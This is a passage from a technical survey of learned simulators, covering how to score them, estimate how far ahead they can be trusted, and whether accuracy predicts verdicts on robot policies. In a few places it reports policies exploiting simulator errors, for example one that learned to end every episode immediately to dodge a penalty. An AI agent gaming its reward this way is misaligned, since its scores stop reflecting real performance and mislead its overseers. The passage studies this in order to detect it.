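Cyclone tracking shows how such an undercount could arise. Tracking programs look for extremes of pressure and wind, which blurring smooths away. Lam and colleagues therefore warn that learned models can lose existing cyclones more often than physics-based models do. They tuned their tracking program and checked that it missed about as many cyclones with GraphCast as with the leading conventional forecast. For cyclones detected in both, GraphCast's median position error was lower. A blurred simulator can thus predict a storm's path well and still need correction before it is used to count storms.

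### Scoring the distribution

Since GraphCast, many developers of weather models have changed what they score. Instead of comparing one prediction with the recording, they run the simulator several times from the same start, with different random numbers, and score the results as a distribution. Brolly's stochastic networks used the *energy score*,

$$S=\mathbb E\,\|\hat X-x\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|\hat X-\hat X'\| ,$$

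where $x$ is the recorded state and $\hat X$ and $\hat X'$ are two independent simulated states from the same start. The first part is the average distance between the simulation and the recording, which grows with the simulator's spread. The second part gives back half the average distance between two simulated states. If the spread is too small, the simulator gains more from this credit than it loses by spreading out further. If the spread is too large, the opposite is true.

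The worked example shows the difference at a long horizon, where the true distribution has a spread of 1 around zero. Lower scores are better.

| Simulated spread | Squared error | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| 1 (correct) | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.66 |

The energy score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution gives the lowest expected score. Brolly's second proposition is that the expected score at long horizons approaches a constant plus a measure of the difference between the simulator's long-run distribution and the real one, so training no longer rewards a loss of variance.

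Training this way makes single trajectories less accurate. In the table, the correct simulator has twice the squared error of the one with no spread, so a developer who picks a simulator by comparing single long rollouts with recordings will reject the correct one. Training also takes more compute because each example needs at least two rollouts, and Brolly used four.

A good energy score also doesn't prove that rare events have the right frequency. A simulator with a spread of 0.9 has an energy score only 0.3% worse than the correct one, but its state exceeds 4 about one-seventh as often as it should. A simulator that copied the true distribution up to 4 but never produced the extreme event beyond it would score worse by less than one part in a billion. The correct simulator still scores better in theory, but no training run could detect such a small difference in practice.

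Most of the newer weather models use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a simpler version of the energy score that is applied to one number at a time. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes an early use, with two forecasts for every observation. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) lists several later global models that train this way. Its own experiments still trained on rollouts of up to 12 six-hour steps, the same maximum that GraphCast's developers used.

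A score computed on one number at a time can miss how the numbers go together. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), on another of these models, identifies this weakness and adds a score on the waves that make up each weather map. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), a version trained on CRPS alone produced too much small-scale noise, and its error in average temperature near the ground was 0.94 degrees. With an energy score on the waves as well, the error was 0.20 degrees. Whether a robot falls depends on how its joint angles combine, and a model making the equivalent mistake could get the range of every joint right but combine the angles into postures that the robot never adopts.

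Scoring a whole map as one object, as the full energy score does, has not clearly improved forecasts. Lang and colleagues found broadly similar skill whether they trained on CRPS or on an energy score for the whole globe, though the global score did somewhat worse in the tropics. An energy score for small neighbourhoods did somewhat better there. By itself, it may not be strictly proper, because two distributions can agree in every neighbourhood and still differ in how distant places vary together. They therefore combined it with a small amount of the global score.

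Brolly's loss also doesn't directly measure how long an unusual state lasts, because it scores each step of a rollout separately. A robot that leans too far for one step and recovers is in much less danger than one that leans too far for ten steps in a row.

Flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into samples of the next state, is a probabilistic training method that doesn't use these scores. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) compares it with CRPS training. Over 100-step rollouts on four physical systems, the two methods were about equally accurate by most measures. On three of the four systems, the spread of the CRPS-trained models' predictions tended to be closer to their actual error.

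### Matching long-run statistics

Another remedy is to stop scoring distant predictions against the recording and check instead that the simulator's states have the right statistics. Melo, Santiago and Lu (2026), in *Learning to Emulate Chaos*, start from the fact that recordings contain measurement noise. In a chaotic system, noise in the starting state makes squared error grow exponentially with the horizon even if the simulator is perfect. (Once the error has levelled off, the main way to reduce it is to remove variance.)

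They propose the loss

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal L^{(k)}_{\text{MSE}}+\lambda\,W ,$$

where $\mathcal L^{(k)}_{\text{MSE}}$ is the mean squared error after $k$ steps, $W$ measures the difference between real and simulated statistics, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The horizon weights $w_k$ fall to zero well beyond the *mixing time*. If the distribution of states gets closer to its long-run form by a factor $\rho$ at each step, the mixing time is $-1/\ln\rho$. For the one-variable system, the expected state shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, which gives a mixing time of about 9.5 steps. Squared error would then count for the first several steps, while $W$ would take care of the long run.

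To compute $W$, a second network turns each state into a few summary numbers. Melo and colleagues train this network to make the summaries of real and predicted states as different as possible, and they train the simulator to make those summaries alike. The difference is a transport distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Because the second network learns the summaries, developers don't have to decide in advance which statistics matter.

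The tests covered three high-dimensional chaotic systems, with noise in the training data equal to 30% of the normal variation. On a two-dimensional turbulent flow, one version of the method reduced the error in the distribution of several flow quantities from 0.266 to 0.178, but its one-step error rose from 0.202 to 0.221. On Lorenz-96, a simplified atmosphere with 60 variables, a simulator trained on one-step squared error alone was too damped, with a growth rate of 1.62 against a true rate of 2.33. Another version of the method reached 2.34. But on clean data from Lorenz-96, that version reproduced the distribution of states less accurately than a simulator with a growth rate of 1.89, so getting one long-run property right doesn't guarantee the others.

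In these experiments, Melo and colleagues gave the first step a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0, so they tested the statistical term but not the gradual decline of the weights towards the mixing time. A single cutoff might also be hard to choose, because small eddies become unpredictable long before large currents do. A cutoff late enough for the currents would still train the simulator to smooth away the eddies, and one early enough for the eddies would discard useful information about the currents.

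Matching statistics also puts few constraints on how the system moves. A simulator that always predicted no change would match them perfectly, because $W$ compares real states with the simulator's one-step predictions from real states. Only the squared error rules this out. In the one-variable system, a deterministic simulator that multiplies $x$ by a positive constant has the right variance only if the constant is 1, in which case $x$ never changes. The method's theory assumes a system without random forcing, and Melo and colleagues leave systems with random forcing for future work.

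Rare events contribute almost nothing to the reported measures, as with the energy score. A histogram can match closely overall even when the one bin containing the dangerous states is empty.

The method also requires a system that keeps returning to the same range of states, as weather and a steadily walking robot do, so that long-run statistics exist. But a robot that falls and stays down has only one long-run state, and a simulator could match that exactly while getting the robot's behaviour before the fall completely wrong. Melo and colleagues expect that computing the statistics over a limited period would extend the method to temporary behaviour. To test for falls, that period would have to end before the robot hits the ground, and the recordings would need to include enough falls to show what usually comes before one.

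## How can one tell how far ahead a simulator can be trusted?

The most direct check is to compare the simulator's predictions with a recording it was not trained on. The tester loads a stretch of real history, feeds in the actions recorded after it, and compares each prediction with what happened next. The *trust horizon* is the furthest ahead the simulator has predicted with its error staying within a stated tolerance. It depends on the tolerance and the amount of recorded data, as well as on the simulator.

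### Scoring rollouts against simple forecasts

A simulator should at least be more accurate than a forecast made without one. The usual comparison is the no-change baseline, which predicts that the future will match the present and is harder to beat at some horizons than at others. *CST-WM* (2026) tests a model that helps an agent keep a moving target in view. The paper scores predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen frame with the target visible gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. One step ahead, the baseline was hard to beat because the view barely changes. Eight steps ahead, the model scored 0.675 and the baseline scored 0.589.

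Much further ahead, a constant forecast of the average state is harder to beat than a forecast of no change. Once the future no longer depends on the present, the no-change forecast has twice the squared error of the constant one, because the forecast varies as well as the outcome. For the ANYmal robot over 368 steps, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports errors of 1.1 for no change, 0.94 for the average state and 0.54 for simulators trained on rollouts. A simulator with an error of 1.0 would therefore beat the no-change forecast but do worse than the constant one.

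Averaging the error over all 45 numbers in the robot's state can also hide a large error in the one that matters. An error of 4.5 standard deviations in a single number raises the average by only 0.1 standard deviations. A tester interested in falls should therefore score the body's tilt and height separately, if the simulator predicts them.

A test of a simulator's accuracy can itself contain a mistake. The evaluation code released with the Robotic World Model feeds in each joint command one step late. Singh found that this raised the released simulator's measured error by 55% at one step and 37% at 32 steps. The error curves did not reveal the problem, and he found it by asking which command could physically have produced each recorded state.

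A check of a simulator's accuracy also has to run for as long as the safety test it supports. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares two simulators of the ANYmal D robot on a held-out stretch of recorded motion. Up to 32 steps, both predicted every joint angle to within about 1.7 degrees. By step 96, the robot in one simulator had collapsed, though the recorded robot had not. The other simulator's typical joint error was still only 4.6 degrees at step 160. This is one illustrative rollout, but a tester who stopped at step 32 would have seen almost no difference between the two simulators.

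### Longer horizons leave less evidence

The ANYmal recording lasts 200 seconds and is split into ten episodes of about 1,000 rows each. Each check needs 32 rows of history plus one row for every predicted step, so an episode has room for 30 one-step checks without overlap, but only two 368-step checks.

| Forecast | Rows needed | Separate trajectories | Failure rate that 0 failures can't exclude |
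|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 33 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 steps (2 s) | 132 | 70 | 4.2% |
| 368 steps (7.4 s) | 400 | 20 | 14% |
| 900 steps (18 s) | 932 | 10 | 26% |
| 3,000 steps (1 min) | 3,032 | 0 | No limit |

The last column gives the highest failure rate at which a simulator would still have a 5% chance of staying within tolerance on every trajectory tested. At 7.4 seconds, a simulator that passed every test could still fail on one trajectory in seven.

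Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume the trajectories are independent, but two trajectories from the same episode share a robot, a gait and often a walking speed. The whole recording covers about 20 combinations of speed and turning rate, all on flat ground.

Starting a new trajectory at every row adds no evidence, because the trajectories overlap. In an early analysis, Singh used 3,200 overlapping trajectories that came from only four independent ones. The worst 5% accounted for 92.6% of the total error, and they all came from two brief passages of the recording that he had sampled repeatedly. He had concluded that the released simulator was worse than the no-change baseline, but he withdrew the claim when it failed on separate trajectories. With only four independent trajectories, there is a one-in-eight probability that one of two equally good simulators would beat the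 other on all four by chance.

### What a short check misses

Long checks use so much data that developers have an incentive to rely on short ones. Singh showed the risk of this by *pruning* simulators, which means setting their smallest weights to zero so that they run on less hardware. Singh then measured how much of the original simulator's advantage over the no-change baseline each pruned copy kept.

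| Change to the simulator | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97% | 95% |
| 20% of weights removed | 97% | 95% | 80% | 57% |
| 30% of weights removed | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

A one-step check would miss most of the damage from removing 30% of the weights. Over two seconds, the simulator lost most of its advantage, and over 7.4 seconds it was worse than predicting no change. Another 500 training updates repaired the damage.

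The error at individual steps first exceeded the baseline's at step 57, a failure within the two seconds that even the 39% doesn't show. The robot repeats its stride every 27 steps, and a forecast of no change probably becomes more accurate for a moment whenever the legs return to the same position. That could explain why the error first exceeded the baseline's just after two full strides. A tester should therefore plot the error at every step instead of sampling a few.

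These percentages don't apply to other simulators. Rounding the weights of the developers' released model to 8 bits tripled its error over 100 steps, from 0.40 to 1.21, while the baseline's error was 0.80.

### Four ways to rank simulators

A developer choosing among many simulators wants a quick check that ranks them correctly. Singh compared four such checks. Two of them, the error at one step and the error over eight steps, use recorded futures. The two that need no recorded future are the growth rate and the *kinematic residual*, which measures whether the predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. The residual resembles the consistency measure of Schäfer and colleagues, but Singh used it to compare simulators rather than to diagnose one.

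The table gives each check's rank correlation with the error over 100 steps. A value of +1 means the check ranks the simulators in the same order as their 100-step errors, and −1 means it ranks them in the reverse order. The two largest groups use the Robotic World Model's design and include many pruned or otherwise compressed copies.

| Check | Main group (97) | Five-split group (255) | Feed-forward (13) | RSSM (12) | Transformer (13) |
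|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step error | +0.32 | +0.78 | −0.69 | +0.88 | −0.61 |
| Eight-step error | +0.84 | +0.95 | +0.76 | +0.86 | +0.73 |
| Growth rate | +0.80 | +0.67 | +0.84 | +0.26 | +0.87 |
| Kinematic residual | +0.95 | +0.96 | +0.76 | +0.94 | +0.98 |

One-step error is an unreliable guide to long-run error because the relationship between them depends on how the simulators differ. Among compressed copies of one simulator, those with lower one-step error usually had lower long-run error too (rank correlation +0.89). Among the 57 separately trained simulators in the main group, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher long-run error (−0.50), because training on single steps reduces one-step error but increases later error.

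The growth rate gave mixed results as a replacement for one-step error. It ranked simulators better by 0.48 in the main group, under a rule that Singh had fixed in advance, but one-step error was better by 0.12 in the five-split group. Compressed copies make up 200 of that group's 255 simulators, and moderate pruning makes predictions worse without detectably changing how fast errors grow. A negative growth rate also does not show that a simulator is safe to use. Of the 17 simulators in the main group that did worse than predicting no change over 100 steps, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below.

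The kinematic residual has the best figures in the table, but Singh could not show in a primary test that it was better than eight-step error. Its correlation also fell from 0.95 to 0.83 when a policy supplied the commands, as it would in a closed-loop test. The simulators within each group share training data and test trajectories, so his main intervals understate the uncertainty. When he allowed for this, three of the 13 planned comparisons became inconclusive.

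Eight-step error is therefore the safest of the four for choosing among similar simulators. It requires little more recording than a one-step check, and it never ranked any of these groups backwards. But a correct ranking doesn't show how far ahead a simulator can be trusted, since the best one in a group can still fail after one second.

### No alarm during the rollout

A check that ranks whole simulators might also show, during a rollout, when the predictions have stopped being useful. A tester could then discard the rest of that run. Singh looked for a signal that marks the steps where a simulator becomes worse than predicting no change, and found none.

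A score based on kinematic consistency had an AUROC of 0.54, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.68, which includes the 0.50 expected from guessing. The growth rate at each step had an AUROC of 0.50. A step counter that treated later steps as less reliable had an AUROC of 0.64.

He also used the signals to decide when to replace the simulated state with the recorded one. Corrections triggered by the kinematic score left 10% more error over 368 steps than the same number of corrections at regular intervals. Disagreement between models did no better than the schedule either. (A closed-loop test allows neither kind of correction, since no recording shows where the real robot would be.)

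The likely reason is that a prediction can be consistent but wrong. A simulated robot can slowly veer off course while its joint angles match its joint speeds perfectly. Forcing the two to match more closely multiplied the forecast error over 368 steps by 2.3, because the relation between them is only approximate at 50 steps per second.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. They should agree when the recordings are enough to determine what happens next, and may differ when they are not. The released ANYmal simulator has five output networks, or heads, attached to one shared network. At each step, the code calculates the standard deviation of their predictions.

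This spread ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of +0.90 at 100 steps. This is partly because errors grow during a rollout, and anything else that grows will correlate with them. But from eight steps onward, the spread ranked errors better than the step number did, and its correlation was still +0.42 after Singh accounted for the step and the rollout.

The predicted spread was far too small, so only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation at 100 steps, instead of 68%. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. A developer who corrected the spread using a one-step test would still be far too confident about a two-second run.

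The correction grows because the released code averages the five heads' predictions after every step and gives all five heads the average as their next input. Suppose each head makes an independent error of typical size 1 at each step, and errors neither grow nor shrink afterwards. The error of the average is then about 0.45 after one step and 4.5 after 100. But the spread between the heads is still about 1 after 100 steps, because they start each step from the same state and their disagreement reflects almost only the latest step's errors.

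When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. But the spread is still too small even at one step, and the heads share 89% of their weights, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the shared network's output. Five networks he trained separately were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still much too confident.

Each head also predicts a standard deviation of its own, which is supposed to represent random variation in the robot. The training loss makes this useless. It draws a random sample from the head's prediction, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and squares the sample's distance from the recorded value $y$. On average this gives

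$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma$ is zero, however variable the robot is. On artificial data with known noise, the predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small.

Rescaling the spread separately at each horizon fixes part of the problem. Singh fitted one multiplier per horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of 68% at all six horizons he tested. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, it was 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors, which matter most in a safety test, are more common than in a bell curve. The released simulator may also have trained on these episodes. On episodes that Singh's own simulators had never seen, the multipliers often gave the wrong coverage.

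Rescaling does not help when all the predictors make the same mistake. For example, five heads trained on a recording without falls can all predict that a stumbling robot will recover.

### Calculating a trust horizon

None of the checks so far states how many steps a tester may rely on. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, calculates such a number from a simulator's typical one-step error $\delta$ and its growth rate per step $\lambda$. The formula is the earlier bound on rollout error, with typical values in place of worst cases and $e^{\lambda}$ in place of $L$:

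$$\widehat{\text{Err}}(H)=\delta\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}e^{\lambda t}.$$

The candidate trust horizon is the largest $H$ for which the accumulated error stays within the tolerance. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 0.5, the horizon is 50 steps if $\lambda$ is zero and 25 steps if $\lambda$ is 0.05.

Since $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are estimates, the formula might promise too much. Wang adds a safety factor by *conformal calibration*, which sets a margin from the errors that a method made on earlier cases:

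1. Run a set of audits, each of which measures how long a simulator's rollouts really stay within tolerance.
2. For each audit, find the smallest multiplier, at least 1, that makes the calculated horizon no longer than the measured one.
3. Choose a factor large enough for 90% of the audits.
4. Multiply the error curve by this factor before calculating the horizon of a new simulator or situation.

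The calculated horizon will then be no longer than the true one at least 90% of the time, provided the new case is *exchangeable* with the earlier audits. This means that nothing distinguishes it from them in advance, as if someone had drawn it at random from all the cases.

In Wang's 50 audits, the calculated horizon never exceeded the measured one, so the safety factor was 1. With no violations in 50 audits, the true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the audits fall into four families of related runs. The calculated horizon was typically two-thirds of the measured one. All these horizons were between one and eight steps, so the audits don't test whether the method works at 100 steps.

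At longer horizons the formula may be too cautious to use. The released ANYmal simulator has a one-step error of 0.083 and a growth rate of 0.70 per second, or 0.014 per step. If the tolerance is the no-change baseline's error of 0.80, the formula gives a trust horizon of nine steps, but the simulator's measured error over 100 steps is only 0.40. Like the bound, the formula doesn't account for errors that cancel.

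Wang mainly studies *equivariant* simulators, in which rotating the table and the robot's movements by 90 degrees rotates the forecast by the same amount. If the real dynamics have the same symmetry, a horizon measured in one orientation holds in all of them. Gravity limits this to rotations about the vertical axis. Exchangeability can fail for ordinary simulators. When Wang calibrated one of these on one of eight orientations, the calculated horizon was too long in 40% of the checks on the others. Calibrating on four orientations reduced this to 11%. Another ordinary simulator's horizons were never too long in the checks, but they were shorter than necessary.

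*Certified World Models*, by the same author, offers a stronger-sounding "predictability certificate". For an equivariant simulator, it proves that the error is the same in any two situations related by a symmetry. It doesn't prove that the error is small. If a simulator always mispredicts a collision in one orientation, the certificate guarantees only that it will mispredict the collision equally badly in all the others.

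When the symmetry is only approximate, the certificate holds for a limited time. If errors grow at rate $\lambda$, the horizon is roughly $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\lambda$ for a tolerance $\epsilon$, so making the tolerance ten times stricter shortens the horizon by $2.3/\lambda$ steps. If errors neither grow nor shrink, the discrepancy increases in proportion to time until it exceeds the tolerance. If they shrink, the discrepancy settles at a fixed level, which may or may not be acceptable.

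The accuracy of such a calculation depends on the growth rate it uses. On a 40-variable version of Lorenz-96, an equivariant simulator closely matched the true growth rates. An ordinary simulator trained on the same data overestimated the largest rate by a factor of about 3.4, which would make the calculated horizon too short by about the same factor. An excessively damped simulator would be more dangerous, because its low growth rate would make the calculated horizon too long. For published models without built-in symmetry, the paper therefore treats the calculated horizon as a candidate and compares it with held-out rollouts. If the two disagree, the method corrects the candidate or gives no answer. The tester then needs long recordings again.

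### One jump or two

Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, describe a check that needs no recorded future and only one network. It works with simulators that take the horizon as an input and can jump directly to any time $T$. The tester predicts the state at $T$ in one jump, then again in two jumps of $T/2$, and measures the difference:

$$\hat e(s,T)=\big\|f(s,T)-f\big(f(s,T/2),\,T/2\big)\big\| .$$

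In the real system, a single jump of length $T$ and two half-jumps of length $T/2$ lead to the same state, so if the predictions disagree, at least one is wrong. Suppose each jump has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and the real system multiplies a small difference by at most $L$ over a time $T/2$. The single jump contributes at most $\varepsilon$ to the disagreement. The second half-jump contributes at most another $\varepsilon$, and the error of the first half-jump grows to at most $L\varepsilon$, so the total is at most $\varepsilon(2+L)$.

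The bound means that an accurate simulator must have a small disagreement, but an inaccurate simulator can have one too. When Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only to agree with themselves, the disagreement fell by about six orders of magnitude while the prediction error stayed the same, because the networks had learned to return their input unchanged. The check therefore requires a simulator that has learned from real outcomes at both $T$ and $T/2$.

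With such training, the check was useful on simulations of a chemical reaction, a gas with shock waves, and a ball bouncing in a box. Its task was to identify the worst quarter of predictions, at horizons from two to 64 steps and on both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The AUROC was above 0.5, the level expected by chance, in 53 of 54 cases, with a median of 0.76. On familiar conditions at the three longest horizons, it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.77 for disagreement among three separately trained networks. Sending the most suspicious quarter of cases to a conventional solver reduced the average error by 43 to 52%. Sending a random quarter would have reduced it by about 25%.

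The exception was the ball under unfamiliar gravity and bounciness, where the AUROC was 0.44 at 16 steps, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.55 at 64 steps. Both routes could miscount the same collisions with the walls and agree on the wrong position. This is worrying for anyone testing a legged robot, whose falls depend on contact with the ground. The three systems also have no agent acting on them. In a closed-loop test, the policy would need to choose actions during the predicted interval, so one prediction could not cover all of it.

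### When a new policy changes the test

Every method that calibrates on recordings assumes that the test will resemble those recordings. A new policy can break this assumption even if the robot, the simulator and the physics stay the same, because the policy chooses different actions and reaches different states.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect with a published world model and 192 one-step transitions from a real Franka robot arm. The model predicts a numerical description of the next camera image. They used conformal calibration to set a margin around each prediction that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Then they changed how often each transition appeared, so that small arm movements were common in the calibration data and large ones were common in the test. The model makes larger errors on large movements, so as the difference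 between the two sets increased, the share of true outcomes within the margin fell from 90% to 82%, 69% and finally 55%.

The remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that the new policy makes more common. If $b$ is the old policy and $t$ the new one, the correct weight for state $s$ and action $a$ is

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_t(s)}{d_b(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)},$$

where $d$ is how often a policy visits the state and $\pi$ is how often it takes the action there. With these weights, coverage under the strongest shift returned to 91%. Mittal and Gupta obtained almost the same result when they estimated the weights with a classifier that learned to tell the old cases from the new.

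The correction reduces the effective sample size. Under the strongest shift, a few heavily weighted transitions dominated, so 500 calibration draws were equivalent to only 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at five increased the effective sample size, but coverage fell to 84%.

All of this concerns a single step, but over a rollout the weights for successive actions multiply. If an equally strong and independent shift occurred at every step, 500 recorded trajectories would be equivalent to about 11 after two steps and fewer than two after three. Real shifts are often milder, but they can accumulate a great deal over a safety test of 100 steps.

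Reweighting also requires that the recordings contain everything the new policy might do. Mittal and Gupta guaranteed this by drawing the calibration and test cases from the same 192 transitions. A real test can't guarantee it, and some of the ANYmal policies strayed far from the training data. If a policy reaches a state that the old one never visited, $d_b(s)$ is zero and the weight is undefined, so the tester has to record the real robot in that state.

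## Does an accurate simulator give the right verdict on a policy?

A simulator with low prediction error can still give the wrong verdict on a policy, such as whether a robot will fall. Policies for the ANYmal robot passed in simulators that were accurate on recordings, but fell every time in a physics engine. Another simulator predicted two seconds of motion more accurately than the developers' own simulator, yet showed frequent falls for a policy that hardly ever falls.

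### How error and verdict come apart

A held-out test averages the simulator's error over the states and actions in a recording, $D$. A verdict depends on the error in the states that the policy $\pi$ reaches, for the actions it takes there:

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\text{error}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{compared with}\quad \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\text{error}(s,a)\big].$$

A simulator can have a small average error on the recorded data but a large one on the situations the policy encounters, if those situations are rare in the recording. Some errors also matter more than others. For example, a small error in the predicted tilt of a stumbling robot can reverse the verdict on the policy.

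Training a policy inside the simulator makes this worse. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's real score and $\hat J(\pi)$ its simulated one, then

$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+\big[\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big].$$

Training raises $\hat J$. It can do this through better behaviour, which raises $J$, or through behaviour that the simulator wrongly rewards, which raises the bracketed term. It is impossible to tell from the simulated score alone which term has risen. Success that comes from the bracketed term is called *model exploitation*.

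Overestimates can arise even if the simulator has no overall bias. Suppose 100 policies all succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator's estimates are right on average but typically off by five percentage points. The policy with the best simulated score will look about 12 percentage points better than it is. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, measured a similar effect when choosing policies for a simulated lunar lander. The best of 20 saved policies averaged 217 points on the 100 landings used to choose it, and 190 on 100 new ones. Luck in the choice of landings caused that drop, but luck in a simulator's errors inflates the best score in the same way.

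A policy trained elsewhere has had no chance to adapt to the simulator's errors, so its first test in the simulator avoids the worst of the problem. But the policy can still reach states where the simulator is wrong.

### Policies trained in the ANYmal simulators

Singh trained walking policies in 33 simulators of the ANYmal robot and tested the policies in his MuJoCo model of it. The false passes, where a policy passed in the simulator but failed in MuJoCo, came from the first three simulators. These were rebuilt from a recording without falls, so they hardly ever predicted a fall.

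The recording also covered few of the commands used in training, which set the simulated robot's walking speed and turning rate. Only 12.8% of them were close to a command in the recording. The policies that failed strayed at least 6.6 times as far from the training data as the developers' own policy did. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator, which had learned from far more data, strayed only 1.9 times as far.

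To counter exploitation, the developers subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator's five output heads disagree. Singh rebuilt a five-head simulator on the same recording and trained two policies with this penalty. One stood still, and the other fell in every physics episode. This simulator predicted a fall by about step 17 in every simulated episode, which is the opposite fault from the first three simulators.

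Singh then compared the released simulator with eight compressed copies of it, training two policies in each. He fixed three tests in advance, and all three were inconclusive. The first tested whether error over 100 steps ranks simulators by the reward their policies earn in MuJoCo. The rank correlation was +0.23, with an interval from −0.87 to +0.81. The other two tested whether the growth rate ranks simulators better than one-step error does, and whether the kinematic residual ranks them better than eight-step error does.

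The reward itself turned out to be a poor measure. Policies from the two most damaged simulators ignored every command and stood still. They never fell, and their rewards ranked third and fourth out of nine. Singh therefore introduced a walking score, which gives each step the value

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v-c\|^2+(\omega-c_\omega)^2}{0.25}\right),$$

where $v$ and $\omega$ are the robot's velocity and turning rate, and $c$ and $c_\omega$ are the commanded ones. Every step after a fall scores zero. Averaged over 96 episodes of 20 seconds, the developers' policy scores 0.942 and standing still scores 0.069.

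By this score, three of the nine simulators produced policies that walk, and these three also had the lowest prediction errors. But Singh noticed this link between accuracy and walking only afterwards, and the nine simulators differ only in how much compression had damaged them. Even the walking policies fell in 31 to 45% of episodes, probably because Singh could only do short training runs on his laptop.

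### A more accurate simulator that fails a good policy

Broader data should solve the problem if the narrow recording is its only cause. Singh generated six million transitions in MuJoCo from the developers' policy, 22 of his own policies, and heavily disturbed or random motion. He trained new five-head simulators on them. In what he calls the walk test, he then ran the developers' policy, which rarely falls in MuJoCo, inside each simulator.

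| Simulator | Error at 1 step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps | Simulated falls in the walk test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released by the developers | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| New, trained on six million transitions | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

On the physics Singh used for his tests, the new simulator was more accurate at every horizon up to two seconds, yet it gave a failing verdict to a policy that walks well. Its error at 368 steps would have been a warning sign, unlike its errors at the shorter horizons.

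Singh traces part of the failure to his own mistakes. His training loss gave much less weight to body tilt and vertical speed than the developers' loss does, and a fall depends on both. He also stopped training after the simulator had seen at most a fifth of its data. The result is therefore weak evidence about large datasets in general, but it shows that a simulator with a low average error can still give the wrong verdict.

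A policy clearly exploited a version of the simulator that had half as much training. As Singh trained the policy, its simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. The penalty for disagreement was larger than any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately.

### Eighteen copies that predicted better

In his last study, Singh gradually changed copies of the released simulator, which was known to produce walking policies, by fine-tuning them on motion from MuJoCo. He saved copies after between 5 and 1,280 updates, and varied the learning rate, the kind of motion and the length of the training rollouts across runs. He tested 18 copies by training two policies in each, and a third if the first two disagreed. A copy failed if most of the policies trained in it had a walking score below 0.15. The two policies trained in the released simulator had scored 0.61 and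 0.57.

All 18 copies predicted the test physics more accurately than the released simulator at one step and at eight steps, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 updates were enough to make every copy fail. At a tenth of that rate, copies passed after 80 updates but failed after 160. Most copies were less accurate than the released simulator at longer range, with only two improving on it at 100 steps and only two at 368.

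The next table gives the rank correlation between each of several checks and the walking scores, across the 18 copies and the original. The figures for 8 and 368 steps follow from differences Singh reports.

| Check | Rank correlation with walking |
|---|---|
| Error at 8 steps | about −0.4 |
| Error at 100 steps | +0.16 |
| Error at 368 steps | about +0.3 |
| Walk test: how well the trusted policy follows commands | +0.79 |
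| Walk test: how little the five heads disagree | +0.84 |

Ranking by eight-step error, the safest quick check for predicting long-run error, put some of these simulators above better ones. The three copies with the lowest eight-step error all failed.

The study's main tests were all inconclusive. The interval for the 100-step error runs from −0.34 to +0.65, so this measure could be useful, useless or misleading. Singh also couldn't establish that the growth rate was better than one-step error, or that the kinematic residual was better than eight-step error. The walk test did beat eight-step error, but only in secondary tests, and eight-step error is easy to beat because it ranks in reverse order.

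A more serious doubt is that the walk test may measure only how far a simulator has moved from the original. All 19 simulators descend from the one in which the developers' policy learned to walk. As fine-tuning moved a copy further from that original, the old policy may have done worse inside it, and its new policies may also have become worse. The test also requires a policy already known to be good, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

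Singh also ranked the simulators by how often the trusted policy fell inside them, which is the number a safety tester would look at first. Unlike the walk test, this ranking didn't work, because falls were too rare in every simulator.

Nobody yet knows why better predictions led to worse policies. Fine-tuning may have made the five heads disagree more, which would have increased the penalty for walking. Singh hasn't tested this.

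### A planner that gets worse as predictions improve

Smolyanskiy and Shock found the same separation in LunarLander, a game in which a craft must land softly on a pad. They trained a recurrent state-space model on 872 landings and crashes flown by two people. A planner then flew the craft. At each step, it tried 384 action sequences in this model, looking 25 steps ahead, and refined the best of them over four rounds. It executed only the first action before planning again.

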